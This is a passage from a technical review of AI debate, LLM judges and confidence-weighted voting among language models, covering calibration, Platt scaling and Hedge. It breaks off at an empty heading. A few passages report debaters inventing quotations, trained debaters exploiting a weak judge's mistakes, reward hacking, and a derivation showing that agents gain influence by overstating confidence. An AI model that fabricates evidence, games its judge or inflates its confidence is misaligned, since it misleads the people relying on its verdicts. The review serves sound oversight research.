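Tone barely affected human judges' accuracy. Nine people marked 100 of the factual answers, with three people assigned to each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain answers, 87.3% for the ones that expressed certainty and 87.0% for the hedged ones. But they too had a reference answer, so the result shows that people can ignore tone when they can check an answer. This is consistent with experiments in which people relied on tone when they couldn't check.

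All five model judges are now old. Larger models were generally less sensitive to the wording, so current judges may be even less sensitive. However, in Ni's 2026 experiment, assertive wording still misled Qwen3.5-27B, a more recent model.

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, tested judges that had a scoring rubric but no reference answer. They wrote a confident and a hedged answer to each of 100 job interview questions, keeping the content the same. Seven models, most of them small, scored the answers out of five. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, which is 20% lower. (The abstract's figure of 25.6% roughly matches the gap as a share of the lower score.)

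The models' comments suggest that they mistook confident wording for better answers. In a sample of 22 interviews, Llama 70B credited the candidate with at least a basic technical understanding in 7 of the 11 confident interviews but only 2 of the 11 hedged ones. It praised the clarity of the answers in 8 of the confident interviews and none of the hedged ones. Like EMBER, this experiment isolates the effect of wording, but it had no opponent who could point out that the two candidates had said the same thing.

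### When only the false side sounds sure

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) set a neutral explanation of a right answer against a forceful defence of a wrong one. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to draw out common misconceptions. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each time using the same model for both speakers and the judge. Each speaker had one turn, so neither could reply to the other.

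The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge chose the wrong answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weighted each verdict by the judge's confidence:

confidence-weighted persuasion override rate = (total confidence of wrong verdicts) / (total confidence of all verdicts)

The confidence in this formula is how sure the judge is of its verdict, not how sure the debater sounded. It equals the judge's 1-to-5 rating of its own verdict, divided by 5 and multiplied by the probability the judge assigned to the answer it chose. For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

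Suppose a judge gets three verdicts out of ten wrong. The plain rate is 30%, and so is the weighted rate if the judge is equally confident every time. If its confidence is 0.9 in the wrong verdicts and 0.5 in the right ones, the weighted rate is 2.7/6.2, or 44%. A high weighted rate means that the judge was often misled, that it was especially confident when misled, or both.

Small models sometimes persuaded their judges of falsehoods, often with high confidence. Most judges had their lowest weighted rates when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Judges usually stated lower confidence when they were wrong, but the largest model, Phi-4, still stated fairly high confidence.

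The experiment does not show how much of this was due to confident wording. Agarwal and Khanna told the false side to avoid any hint of doubt, but also to be emotional and leave out opposing evidence, while the true side always had to be neutral. To separate these effects, they would have needed forceful defences of the right answer and neutral defences of the wrong one. Some judges may also have chosen a wrong answer because they already shared the misconception.

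### Why persuasive debaters can help

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that making debaters more persuasive made judges' verdicts more accurate, which should not happen if judges rewarded only style. The debaters had read a science fiction story and argued for two different answers to a question about it, while the judges had not read the story. Each debater wrote three arguments and could include quotations, which a program checked against the text and marked as verified or unverified. The table gives the judges' accuracy with the most persuasive debaters and consultants.

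| What the judge had | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

To make a speaker more persuasive, the researchers generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated as most convincing. They did not use the right answer to choose between versions. They measured persuasiveness by how often the speaker won. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

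Part of the difference follows from how the two protocols work. The researchers had each consultant argue for the right answer half the time. If the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then

accuracy in consultancy = (a + 1 − b)/2

If a consultant argues for right and wrong answers equally often, a judge who accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones is accurate 75% of the time. If the consultant becomes more persuasive and these rates rise to 95% and 60%, accuracy falls to 67.5%. If the consultant always persuades the judge, accuracy is 50%. In a debate between two copies of the same model, every verdict that one side gains is one that the other loses, so a skill changes accuracy only if it helps one side more than the other.

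In Khan's debates, the true side benefited more, probably because it had better evidence. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters were more likely to invent quotations. Compared with judges who saw both arguments and quotations, judges who saw only arguments were less accurate, and those who saw only quotations were much more accurate. The debaters' own arguments therefore helped the false side, while the quotations limited how far that side could depart from the story.

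When human judges chose the wrong answer in a debate, the most common reason was that the truthful debater had argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations. In consultancy, the most common reason was that judges failed to get the important quotations from a consultant defending a wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent presents those quotations for the judge.

In this study, "persuasive" covers everything that wins a verdict, including evidence, clarity and tone, so the study does not isolate the effect of confidence. It shows that the true side can gain more from persuasion when judges can trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues expect debate to be less useful without such quotations, because a debater could invent a story in which its answer is right. AI judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations even when instructed not to. Other debate rules test the probabilities that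 debaters state.

### Does the result hold on other tasks?

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. Judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy on every task.

Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. Judges who answered without help were a stronger baseline. Debate beat this baseline when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, except when the judge was Gemma 7B, the weakest model. When debaters and judge had the same information, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage. Debate made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate when it judged debates between copies of itself.

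More persuasive debaters still led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was smaller than in Khan's study. The effect was clearest when the judge depended on the debaters for information. On other text questions, the debaters differed less in how often they won and in how accurate they made the judge.

The researchers also looked at cases where the speaker argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text questions without an article, that answer was right 84% of the time. When a consultant argued alone, judges were about equally likely to believe it whether its choice was right or wrong. When the speaker faced an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices but also a few more of the right ones.

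Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the speaker is right. If it chooses correctly with probability p, debate is more accurate than consultancy when

(1 − p) × (accuracy gained on wrong choices) > p × (accuracy lost on right choices)

When the speaker chooses the right answer 84% of the time, an opponent improves the judge's overall accuracy only if the gain on wrong choices is more than 5.25 times the loss on right ones. With an article, the speaker was right 88% of the time, so the gain had to be more than 7.3 times the loss, and consultancy was more accurate overall. An opponent is most useful when the speaker is often wrong. If the speaker is nearly always right, doubting it makes the judge less accurate overall.

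In 2026, Carro and colleagues tested debates about little-known scientific developments with more recent models. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, deciding alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

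The changes for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. People's accuracy did not improve after consultancy; it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, so people had much more room to improve than the models did.

Some of these judges then discussed their verdicts. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, outnumbered judges who were right stated higher average confidence than those who were wrong (81.5 compared with 78.7). They also yielded to the majority more often (in 29.3% of cases compared with 21.1%). The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that higher confidence helped the right answer win.

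None of these experiments trained models to win debates, although training is one of the main reasons to study debate. A debater trained on its judge's verdicts could learn to sound sure whenever that persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that did train debaters. In one, by Wells and others, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, by Kenton and others, debate training reduced reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task as intended) compared with a standard method based on AI feedback.

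To isolate the effect of confidence in a debate, researchers would have to keep both sides' evidence and arguments the same and change only how sure each side sounds. EMBER and the interview test changed only the wording, but neither included an opponent. The Khan, Kenton and Carro studies included opponents but did not vary confidence separately.

### What judges and debaters already believe

A judge's prior beliefs can matter more than either side's tone. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims before and after questioning either two opposing copies of GPT-4o or one consultant. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

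Debate helped mainly by keeping people from switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people who started out right but had little confidence in their answer, 11.8% switched to the wrong answer after a debate and 40.7% after consultancy. Among those who started out right and were at least 70% confident, 13.1% switched after a debate and 26.7% after consultancy. The rate of switching from a wrong answer to the right one did not clearly differ between debate and consultancy.

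Judges with mainstream views ended up 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. When a consultant wrongly contradicted a correct judge, the judge gave up the right answer about half the time. The researchers did not vary how confident the AI systems sounded, so these figures show only the effect of adding an opponent.

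Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments suggest that debate can also strengthen false beliefs. When prompts gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, a false general belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after it heard a single consultant. When prompts gave it a true belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% after a debate but fell from 92% to 75% after it heard a consultant. A consultant could move the judge toward or away from the correct answer, while two opposing debaters seemed to leave it surer of what it already believed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given false beliefs, however, debate corrected some of them, raising its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%.

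Debaters have beliefs too, at least in the sense that they answer a question consistently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded how four models answered 145 moral and other subjective questions, then had them argue both sides. All four won more often when they defended their own answer. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments, it rated the ones models made against their own answers as clearer and more relevant.

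One possible explanation is that models sound more convincing when they defend their own view, but the researchers did not measure how confident the debaters sounded. Another is that the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, often held the same views as the debaters. When both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were debating. The questions had no correct answers, so the results can't show whether debaters' beliefs led the judge towards the truth.

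### How sure are the judges?

Judges can also express confidence, which matters when someone uses their verdicts to train a model or to decide which cases need a second look. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs in which one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The table covers six of the models. As before, "constant" is the Brier score a model would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

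| Judge | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Of the 14 models, only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 scored better than their constants. For the other 12, overconfidence hurt their scores more than the variation in their stated confidence helped. GPT-4o's calibration error was even larger when its confidence was measured by repeated questioning (0.47) or from token probabilities (0.45).

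Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a debate judge. It sometimes reversed its verdict only because the two answers had swapped places, and was still more than 98% confident. Their human judges were underconfident after debates. When the researchers kept only human verdicts with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%.

Rahman's human judges were overconfident, especially when they stated more than 80% confidence. Their Brier score was better after debate (0.231) than after consultancy (0.335), but always stating 70% confidence after a debate would have scored better still, at about 0.21. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, people's verdicts after a debate were correct 61.3% of the time. The 27.6% of verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were correct 75.0% of the time.

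## Does weighting by confidence beat a plain vote among language models?

When several models answer the same question, the baseline is a plain vote on their first answers, which is often more accurate than a single model. Multi-agent debate usually ends in a vote too, so it can outperform a single model even if the discussion doesn't improve the answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven tests. The researchers either counted the votes at once or first let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own. The table gives average accuracy for two models, both now old.

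| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Much of Qwen's gap comes from one test of simple arithmetic, where the immediate vote was right 99% of the time and the vote after two rounds of debate was right 76% of the time. On the other six tests, the two methods were nearly level, at 73.2% and 73.4%. Llama's immediate vote stayed 2.5 points ahead even without the arithmetic test. With a larger Qwen model, voting and debate were within half a point of each other on both tests tried. Debate beat voting on medical questions when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist (84.2% compared with 82.4%).

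Debate can also make a group of different models less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared the accuracy of each group's vote before and after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. In the worst case, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistral agents dropped from 40% to 28% on a general-knowledge test. On school mathematics, six of the ten groups improved.

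In the same groups, a plain vote sometimes did worse than one member working alone. GPT-4o-mini alone was right 83% of the time on the general-knowledge test, but a group in which two Mistral agents could outvote it was right only 66% of the time. Unequal weights can help most in groups like this.

### Why discussion can leave belief flat

Choi and colleagues explain their result with a model in which each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the counts. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

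Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If r of the five answer correctly, every agent's belief in the right answer becomes

new belief = (3 + r) / (5 + 5)

On average r is 3, so the expected belief stays at 60%. The actual belief rises to 70% if four agents answer correctly and falls to 50% if only two do. Choi and colleagues prove that if agents start with the same belief and all hear each other, belief in this model is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value.

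The majority of the five first answers is right 68.3% of the time, which is better than any one agent. In a larger group of independent agents, the most common answer is almost certain to be right, even if each agent is right less than half the time, as long as no wrong answer is more popular than the right one.

One round of debate slightly reduces this advantage. If the five agents update their counts and answer again, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 66.7% of the time. All five have learned from the same answers, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together.

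The prediction that belief stays flat across rounds assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. An agent that could recognise a sound argument would move towards the truth. But in the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, which suggests that reasons made little net difference.

The researchers then changed the rules so that an agent kept its answer once it had given the right one. After five rounds, Qwen scored 68% on a formal-logic test, compared with 50% in ordinary debate. This rule can't be applied without the answer key. Another rule, which can, has agents keep any answer that matched the previous majority. It raised Qwen's average after two rounds from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the immediate vote.

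### What confidence would have to do

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, propose that agents add an answer's stated confidence to its count instead of adding one. In the five-agent example, the update becomes

new belief = (3 + total confidence of right answers) / (5 + total confidence of all answers)

The proof that the expected belief in the right answer rises over the rounds assumes that confidence is positively correlated with correctness. It shows what would happen if confidence were informative, but gives no evidence that models' confidence is.

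The table shows one round of the weighted update for the five agents. For simplicity, it uses one confidence level for all correct answers and one for all wrong answers.

| Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | Expected belief after one round | Accuracy of a vote after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| 99.45% | 97.20% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| 80% | 60% | 62.6% | 71.4% |
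| 60% | 80% | 57.4% | 62.8% |

The second row uses the average final confidence of right and wrong answers from *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Confidence is higher for right answers, so expected belief rises, but too little to make the vote as accurate as an immediate one (68.3%). The theorem compares belief with its earlier value, so it can't show that weighted debate beats a plain vote.

Higher average confidence for right answers is also not quite enough to guarantee that expected belief rises. Suppose right answers are equally likely to carry 100% or 2% confidence, and wrong answers always carry 50%. Right answers then average 51%, but expected belief falls slightly, because doubling an answer's confidence less than doubles its effect on belief. The proof doesn't cover such cases because one step replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages.

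### Training models to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B so that the assumption would hold:

1. A short first stage taught the models to state confidence from 0 to 10. The target for each question was based on how often the model's repeated answers agreed.
2. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 hard questions then rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised it in wrong ones, using a logarithmic proper scoring rule. AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for Qwen and from 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama. Expected calibration error fell, but only to 0.15 and 0.17.
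3. A further stage rewarded models for giving the right answer, with suitable confidence, after reading their peers' answers and confidence. The models began to skip the discussion and output only an answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think".

After training, five agents debated and then took an ordinary majority vote, so confidence could affect the result only by influencing how the agents revised their answers. The researchers compared this with an immediate vote among untrained copies, testing two models on six sets of questions and two subsets, for 16 comparisons in total. The trained debaters did better in 15, with an average gain of 1.9 percentage points. All but two of the gains were below four points. The largest was 6.2 points, for Llama on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in training.

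To see how much of this came from confidence, Zhu and colleagues trained another version to choose among its peers' answers without any reward for confidence. Both versions started from more varied sets of answers, made by picking five from a pool of ten. The confidence-trained version did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points.

On GPQA, however, Llama scored 35.2% with confidence training, 35.0% without it, and 29.0% with the plain vote, so nearly all of the largest gain occurred without confidence. That gain probably came from learning to choose among answers and from a more varied starting set of answers, which takes twice as many samples as the plain vote.

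Even the average difference of 1.6 points doesn't isolate the effect of seeing a peer's confidence, because the two versions received different training. A cleaner test would hide the confidence scores from the trained models and leave everything else unchanged. It would also include a plain vote among the trained models, in case training had improved their first answers.

### Where else confidence can enter

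In ReConcile, which Chen, Saha and Bansal introduced in 2023, different models discuss a question and then take a vote weighted by confidence. In the rule Lin and colleagues give, a function w rescales each agent's stated confidence c into a weight w(c), and the answer with the largest total weight wins.

Rescaling matters because models tend to report high confidence whether or not they are right. Suppose one agent says "yes" at 100% and two say "no" at 70%. Adding the raw percentages gives "no", 140 to 100. If rescaling turns 100% into a weight of 1 and 70% into a weight of 0.3, the answer is "yes", 1 to 0.6. Rescaling makes the vote more responsive to confidence, which helps only if answers given at 100% are much more reliable than those given at 70%.

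DebUnc, by Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang (2024), uses confidence during the discussion, but its final vote is unweighted. It either states a measure of the sender's uncertainty in the text of each message or uses that measure to adjust how much attention the receiving model gives the message. Zhu and colleagues describe the improvements from this kind of method as limited.

Confidence can also be used to weight repeated answers from a single model. The standard method, self-consistency, samples many answers and takes the most common one. CISC, which Taubenfeld and others published in 2025, weights each sample by the model's confidence in it. DeepConf, from the same year, estimates confidence from token probabilities during the reasoning and can discard the lowest-confidence samples before the vote.

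The samples all come from one model, so they share a confidence scale and there is no need to map between different speakers' scales. Weighting still helps only if confidence separates right samples from wrong ones on the same question. A model could be 90% confident in every sample on easy questions and 50% in every sample on hard ones. Its AUROC across questions would be high, but the weighted vote would always match the plain vote.

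### How much of the gain needs calibration?

*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025) compared raw and calibrated confidence in the ConfMAD debate system. GPT-4o-mini debated either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. Each agent saw the other's confidence, and after two rounds the system took the more confident agent's answer.

The researchers calibrated each model's confidence on 200 to 1,000 held-out questions with known answers. Their most reliable method was Platt scaling, which fits two constants, A and B, to the raw confidence s:

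calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(As + B))

The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, over the same debate without confidence. Each figure covers two pairs of models on four tests.

| Source of confidence | Raw | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Raw stated confidence therefore produced about two-thirds of the full gain, and raw token probabilities about half. The rest required questions with known answers.

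The comparison gives confidence weighting an advantage, because a plain vote between two agents can't settle a disagreement. Without confidence, the system chose between their answers at random, so any informative signal would have helped. When the researchers added a third agent, which makes a majority possible, confidence still helped, but less.

Selection doesn't explain the whole gain, however, because Llama's own final answers also improved. On a set of varied reasoning problems, they were right 69.3% of the time without confidence scores and 75.0% with calibrated stated confidence. Seeing the scores, or having to state one, seems to have improved the agents' revisions.

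Calibration can change which agent appears more confident because each model's confidence is rescaled with its own constants. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama initially disagreed on general-knowledge questions and one was right, the right agent had the higher raw stated confidence 48% of the time and the higher Platt-scaled confidence 69% of the time. Yet the system's final accuracy was almost the same, at 82.9% with raw confidence and 83.1% with calibrated confidence. One round of debate may explain this, since raw confidence favoured the right agent 66% of the time in the disagreements that remained afterwards.

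A poor calibration method can be worse than none. Histogram binning, which replaces each stated confidence with the share of held-out answers in the same confidence range that were right, led to lower accuracy than the raw stated confidence in seven of eight comparisons. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 still disagreed on 26 arithmetic problems after one round of debate, and the agent with the right answer had the lower confidence on all 26. The system's accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 69.3% without confidence.

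### Combining the confidence of two agents

Elahi and colleagues tested a method that produces both an answer and a confidence figure for the whole group. They formed 30 pairs from 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The tests covered yes-or-no questions, college-level science, hate speech, and whether a writer supports or opposes something. Each agent answered alone, read its partner's answer and reasoning, and answered again. The researchers calibrated every confidence figure on held-out questions, then combined the figures as follows:

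1. An agent's revised answer replaces its first answer only if its log-odds have risen by more than a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 60% to 70% is too small (0.44), but a rise from 60% to 75% is enough (0.69).
2. If the two agents' surviving answers match, their log-odds are added. If they differ, the more confident agent's answer wins, and the other agent's log-odds are subtracted.
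3. The result is multiplied by a discount, w, because the two agents may be repeating the same evidence.

If one agent is 80% confident and the other 70%, their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.85. The table shows the group's confidence with and without a discount of 0.65, the median value in the experiments.

| Agents' answers | Combined log-odds | Confidence without discount | Confidence with discount |
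|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2.23 | 90% | 81% |
| Different | 0.54 | 63% | 59% |

If the agents erred independently, the second agent's support would raise confidence from 80% to 90%. After the discount, it raises confidence only to 81%. In 118 of 120 settings, the best discount on the held-out questions was below 1, a sign of double counting. Applying the discount cut the average calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 for token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence.

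The discount doesn't change which answer wins, because it shrinks the evidence on both sides by the same proportion. In a larger group, agents who share an error need a separate discount. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Huang and others (a different group from the one behind *Believed but Not Said*) that estimates whether each agent would have voted differently without seeing its neighbours' messages, and gives less weight to votes that depended on those messages.

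Elahi and colleagues' method mainly helped by better indicating which answers to trust. To test this, they withheld the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. On this measure, the method typically scored 2.4 points higher with token probabilities, and 2.2 points higher with stated confidence, than a debate held only when agents disagreed.

The answers themselves improved much less. The researchers scored them with weighted F1, which combines the share of answers in each category that are right with the share of that category's cases the system finds. The baseline was the agent that had done better on held-out questions. Averaged over the five tests, using token probabilities raised the score by 0.7 points over that baseline, and using stated confidence raised it by 1.2. Debating only after a disagreement, without using confidence, raised it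 by 1.0, while debating every question lowered it by 3.6.

Discussion also contributed little to the confidence ranking. Combining the two agents' first answers without debate typically came within 0.08 points of the full method for token probabilities and within 0.45 points for stated confidence. Most of the benefit came from having separate answers to combine, as in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

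### Confidence as a trigger for debate

Confidence can also be used to decide whether to hold a debate. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) found that debate corrected a wrong first answer on 11.9% of medical exam questions and overturned a right one on 6.6%, while using about six times as many tokens as a single model. Debate raised accuracy from 76.6% to 81.9%. A perfect trigger, which would start a debate only when it would correct an error, would have raised accuracy to 88.5%.

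DOWN (Eo and others, 2025) triggers a debate when a model's confidence falls below a threshold. Fan and colleagues object that someone has to tune the threshold on questions with known answers, and that many wrong answers come with high confidence. Low confidence suggests that an answer may be wrong, but a trigger has to predict whether debate would correct it. Debating a question that no agent can answer only adds computation.

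Fan and colleagues' own trigger for debate prompts the model to answer, argue for an alternative, and state its confidence in both. A small classifier combines the confidence with 41 features of the text, including hedges and other signs of hesitation. They report that this cuts token use by up to 92% and raises accuracy by up to 13.5%. Because the classifier was trained on whether the first answer was right, it estimates the benefit of debate only indirectly.

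Elahi and colleagues also tried letting only the more confident agent present its reasoning when one agent started out much more confident than the other. This performed about as well as letting both agents present their reasoning.

Low confidence could also identify an unreliable agent whose messages the others should ignore. In *The Confident Liar*, however, token probabilities only weakly predicted the checking agent's failures.

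### When equal weights are the better choice

Equal weights are safer when there are no questions with known answers for testing or calibrating the agents' confidence. In one of Lin and Hooi's comparisons, when GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 gave different first answers to a reasoning problem and one of them was right, the agent with the higher raw stated confidence was right only 41% of the time. Picking that agent's first answer would have been worse than choosing at random, although the full debate with raw confidence still did two points better than the debate without it.

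Log-odds weights are especially risky with uncalibrated confidence because they grow very quickly near 100%. One agent at 99% outweighs five agents at 70%, and an agent that states 100% has infinite weight. Capping the confidence or adding the percentages directly can reduce this risk by keeping the result closer to a plain vote.

Even well-founded confidence rarely justifies overruling a majority when the agents are similar. To outweigh two independent agents that are each 70% likely to be right, a third must be more than 84% likely to be right. Copies of one model seldom differ that much on the same question, so weighting their votes will change few answers.

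*Debate or Vote* left open why real agents fail to improve on a vote. *Breaking the Martingale Curse* (2026) attributes the failure to correlated errors, which draw agents towards the same wrong answer. If most agents confidently share a misconception, weighting votes by confidence makes the error harder to overturn. A plain vote also gives the wrong answer, but a narrow majority is at least a sign that the answer is in doubt.

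Calibration may also fail on unfamiliar material. Lin and Hooi fitted separate constants for each test and warn that new material may require new ones.

A trial on held-out questions can show whether weighting helps, but only through the questions where weighting changes the verdict. Suppose it changes 30 verdicts out of 500, correcting 20 wrong ones and spoiling 10 right ones. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but if each change were equally likely to help or hurt, a result at least this good would still occur about 5% of the time. A trial of a few hundred questions can therefore detect a large benefit, but it can't reliably detect the gains of one or two points that are typical of these experiments.

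## How can an agent's weight be tied to its past accuracy?

A judge with a record of an agent's past claims can use it in two ways. The judge can correct the agent's confidence by replacing each stated figure with the share of past claims at that confidence that were right. If the agent's "90%" claims have been right 60% of the time, the judge reads the next one as 60%. Or the judge can take the figures at face value but give the agent less weight overall if it has scored badly.

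These remedies can favour different speakers. In the invented table of ten answers, correction would make Speaker A a perfect guide to which answers are right, because "85%" would then mean "wrong". Weighting by Brier score would favour Speaker B, who had the lower average penalty but gave no hint about which answers to doubt.

Correcting an agent's stated confidence requires enough past claims at each level of confidence, or a formula such as the Platt scaling that Lin and Hooi used. Discounting the agent's weight requires only one score per agent. A judge who has corrected an agent's confidence shouldn't also cut its weight for inaccuracy, because the correction has already reduced the claim's influence. Reading a "90%" claim as 60%, for example, lowers its log-odds from 2.20 to 0.41.

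### What overclaiming costs

A proper scoring rule penalises overclaiming, but the penalty may be too small to prevent it. Under the Brier score, an agent that is right 60% of the time has an expected penalty of

saying 60%: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

saying 90%: 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

The difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 exaggeration. An agent still benefits from overclaiming if it values the influence it gains at more than 0.09. In a log-odds vote, that exaggeration multiplies the agent's weight by more than five.

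Suppose the value of influence rises in proportion to stated confidence c, so that the agent gains v × c and loses the Brier penalty. If its true chance of being right is p, it does best to state

c = p + v/2

up to a maximum of 100%. When v is 0.2, an agent that is right 60% of the time says 70%. When v is 0.6, it says 90%. Small exaggerations cost almost nothing, so any reward for influence produces some overclaiming. One response is to make future influence depend on past scores, so that an agent that overclaims now carries less weight later.

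The incentive matters for people, and for models whose developers train them on the resulting rewards. A model that is no longer being trained and isn't given its scores won't change its confidence because of them. Its record helps only by letting the judge decide how much to rely on the model.

### Hedge

Hedge is a simple algorithm for updating weights, and belongs to the family that *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (2012) surveys. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) credits it to Vovk in 1990 and to Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. For yes-or-no questions, it can work as follows:

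1. Every agent starts with a weight of 1.
2. Each agent states the probability that the answer is yes, and the judge takes the weighted average.
3. When the judge learns the true answer, it multiplies each agent's weight by e^(−η × loss). The loss is the agent's Brier penalty on that question, and η is the learning rate, which sets how fast weights change.

Suppose one agent always claims 95% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another claims 65% and is right 65% of the time. Their average losses are 0.3625 and 0.2275. With a learning rate of 1, after 20 questions the second agent will typically have

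e^(20 × (0.3625 − 0.2275)) = e^2.7 ≈ 15

times the weight of the first. If the judge had used the log-odds of their stated confidence, the first agent would have had almost five times the weight of the second.

Nearly all of that gap comes from the first agent overstating its confidence. If it had stated 60%, its actual accuracy, its average loss would have been 0.24, and the second agent would have had only 1.3 times its weight.

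Hedge also comes with a guarantee about its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single agent in hindsight. With K agents, T questions and a suitable learning rate, expected regret is at most

√(T × ln K / 2)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, proved that no smaller bound holds for this algorithm in general. The table shows the bound for five agents.

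| Questions | Maximum regret | Maximum regret per question |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 28.4 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 89.7 | 0.01 |

The bound holds for any sequence of questions and answers, even one chosen by an adversary, and it doesn't require the agents' errors to be independent. It is weak for short records, since a loss of 0.20 per question is most of the 0.25 that an uninformative 50% forecast would lose.

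The Brier score allows a stronger guarantee if the judge averages the forecasts, as Freeman, Pennock and colleagues note in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020). With a learning rate of 1/2, regret is at most 2 × ln K for K agents, or 3.2 for five agents, regardless of the number of questions. The learning rate of 1 in the example is too high for this guarantee. At 1/2, the better agent would have about four times the other agent's weight after 20 questions, instead of 15 times.

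Low regret means doing nearly as well as the best agent, but even the best agent may do poorly. If all the agents share a misconception, Hedge's answers will reflect it. Hedge also doesn't correct any agent's confidence, so it would waste the information in Speaker A's answers.

### Agents that compete for weight

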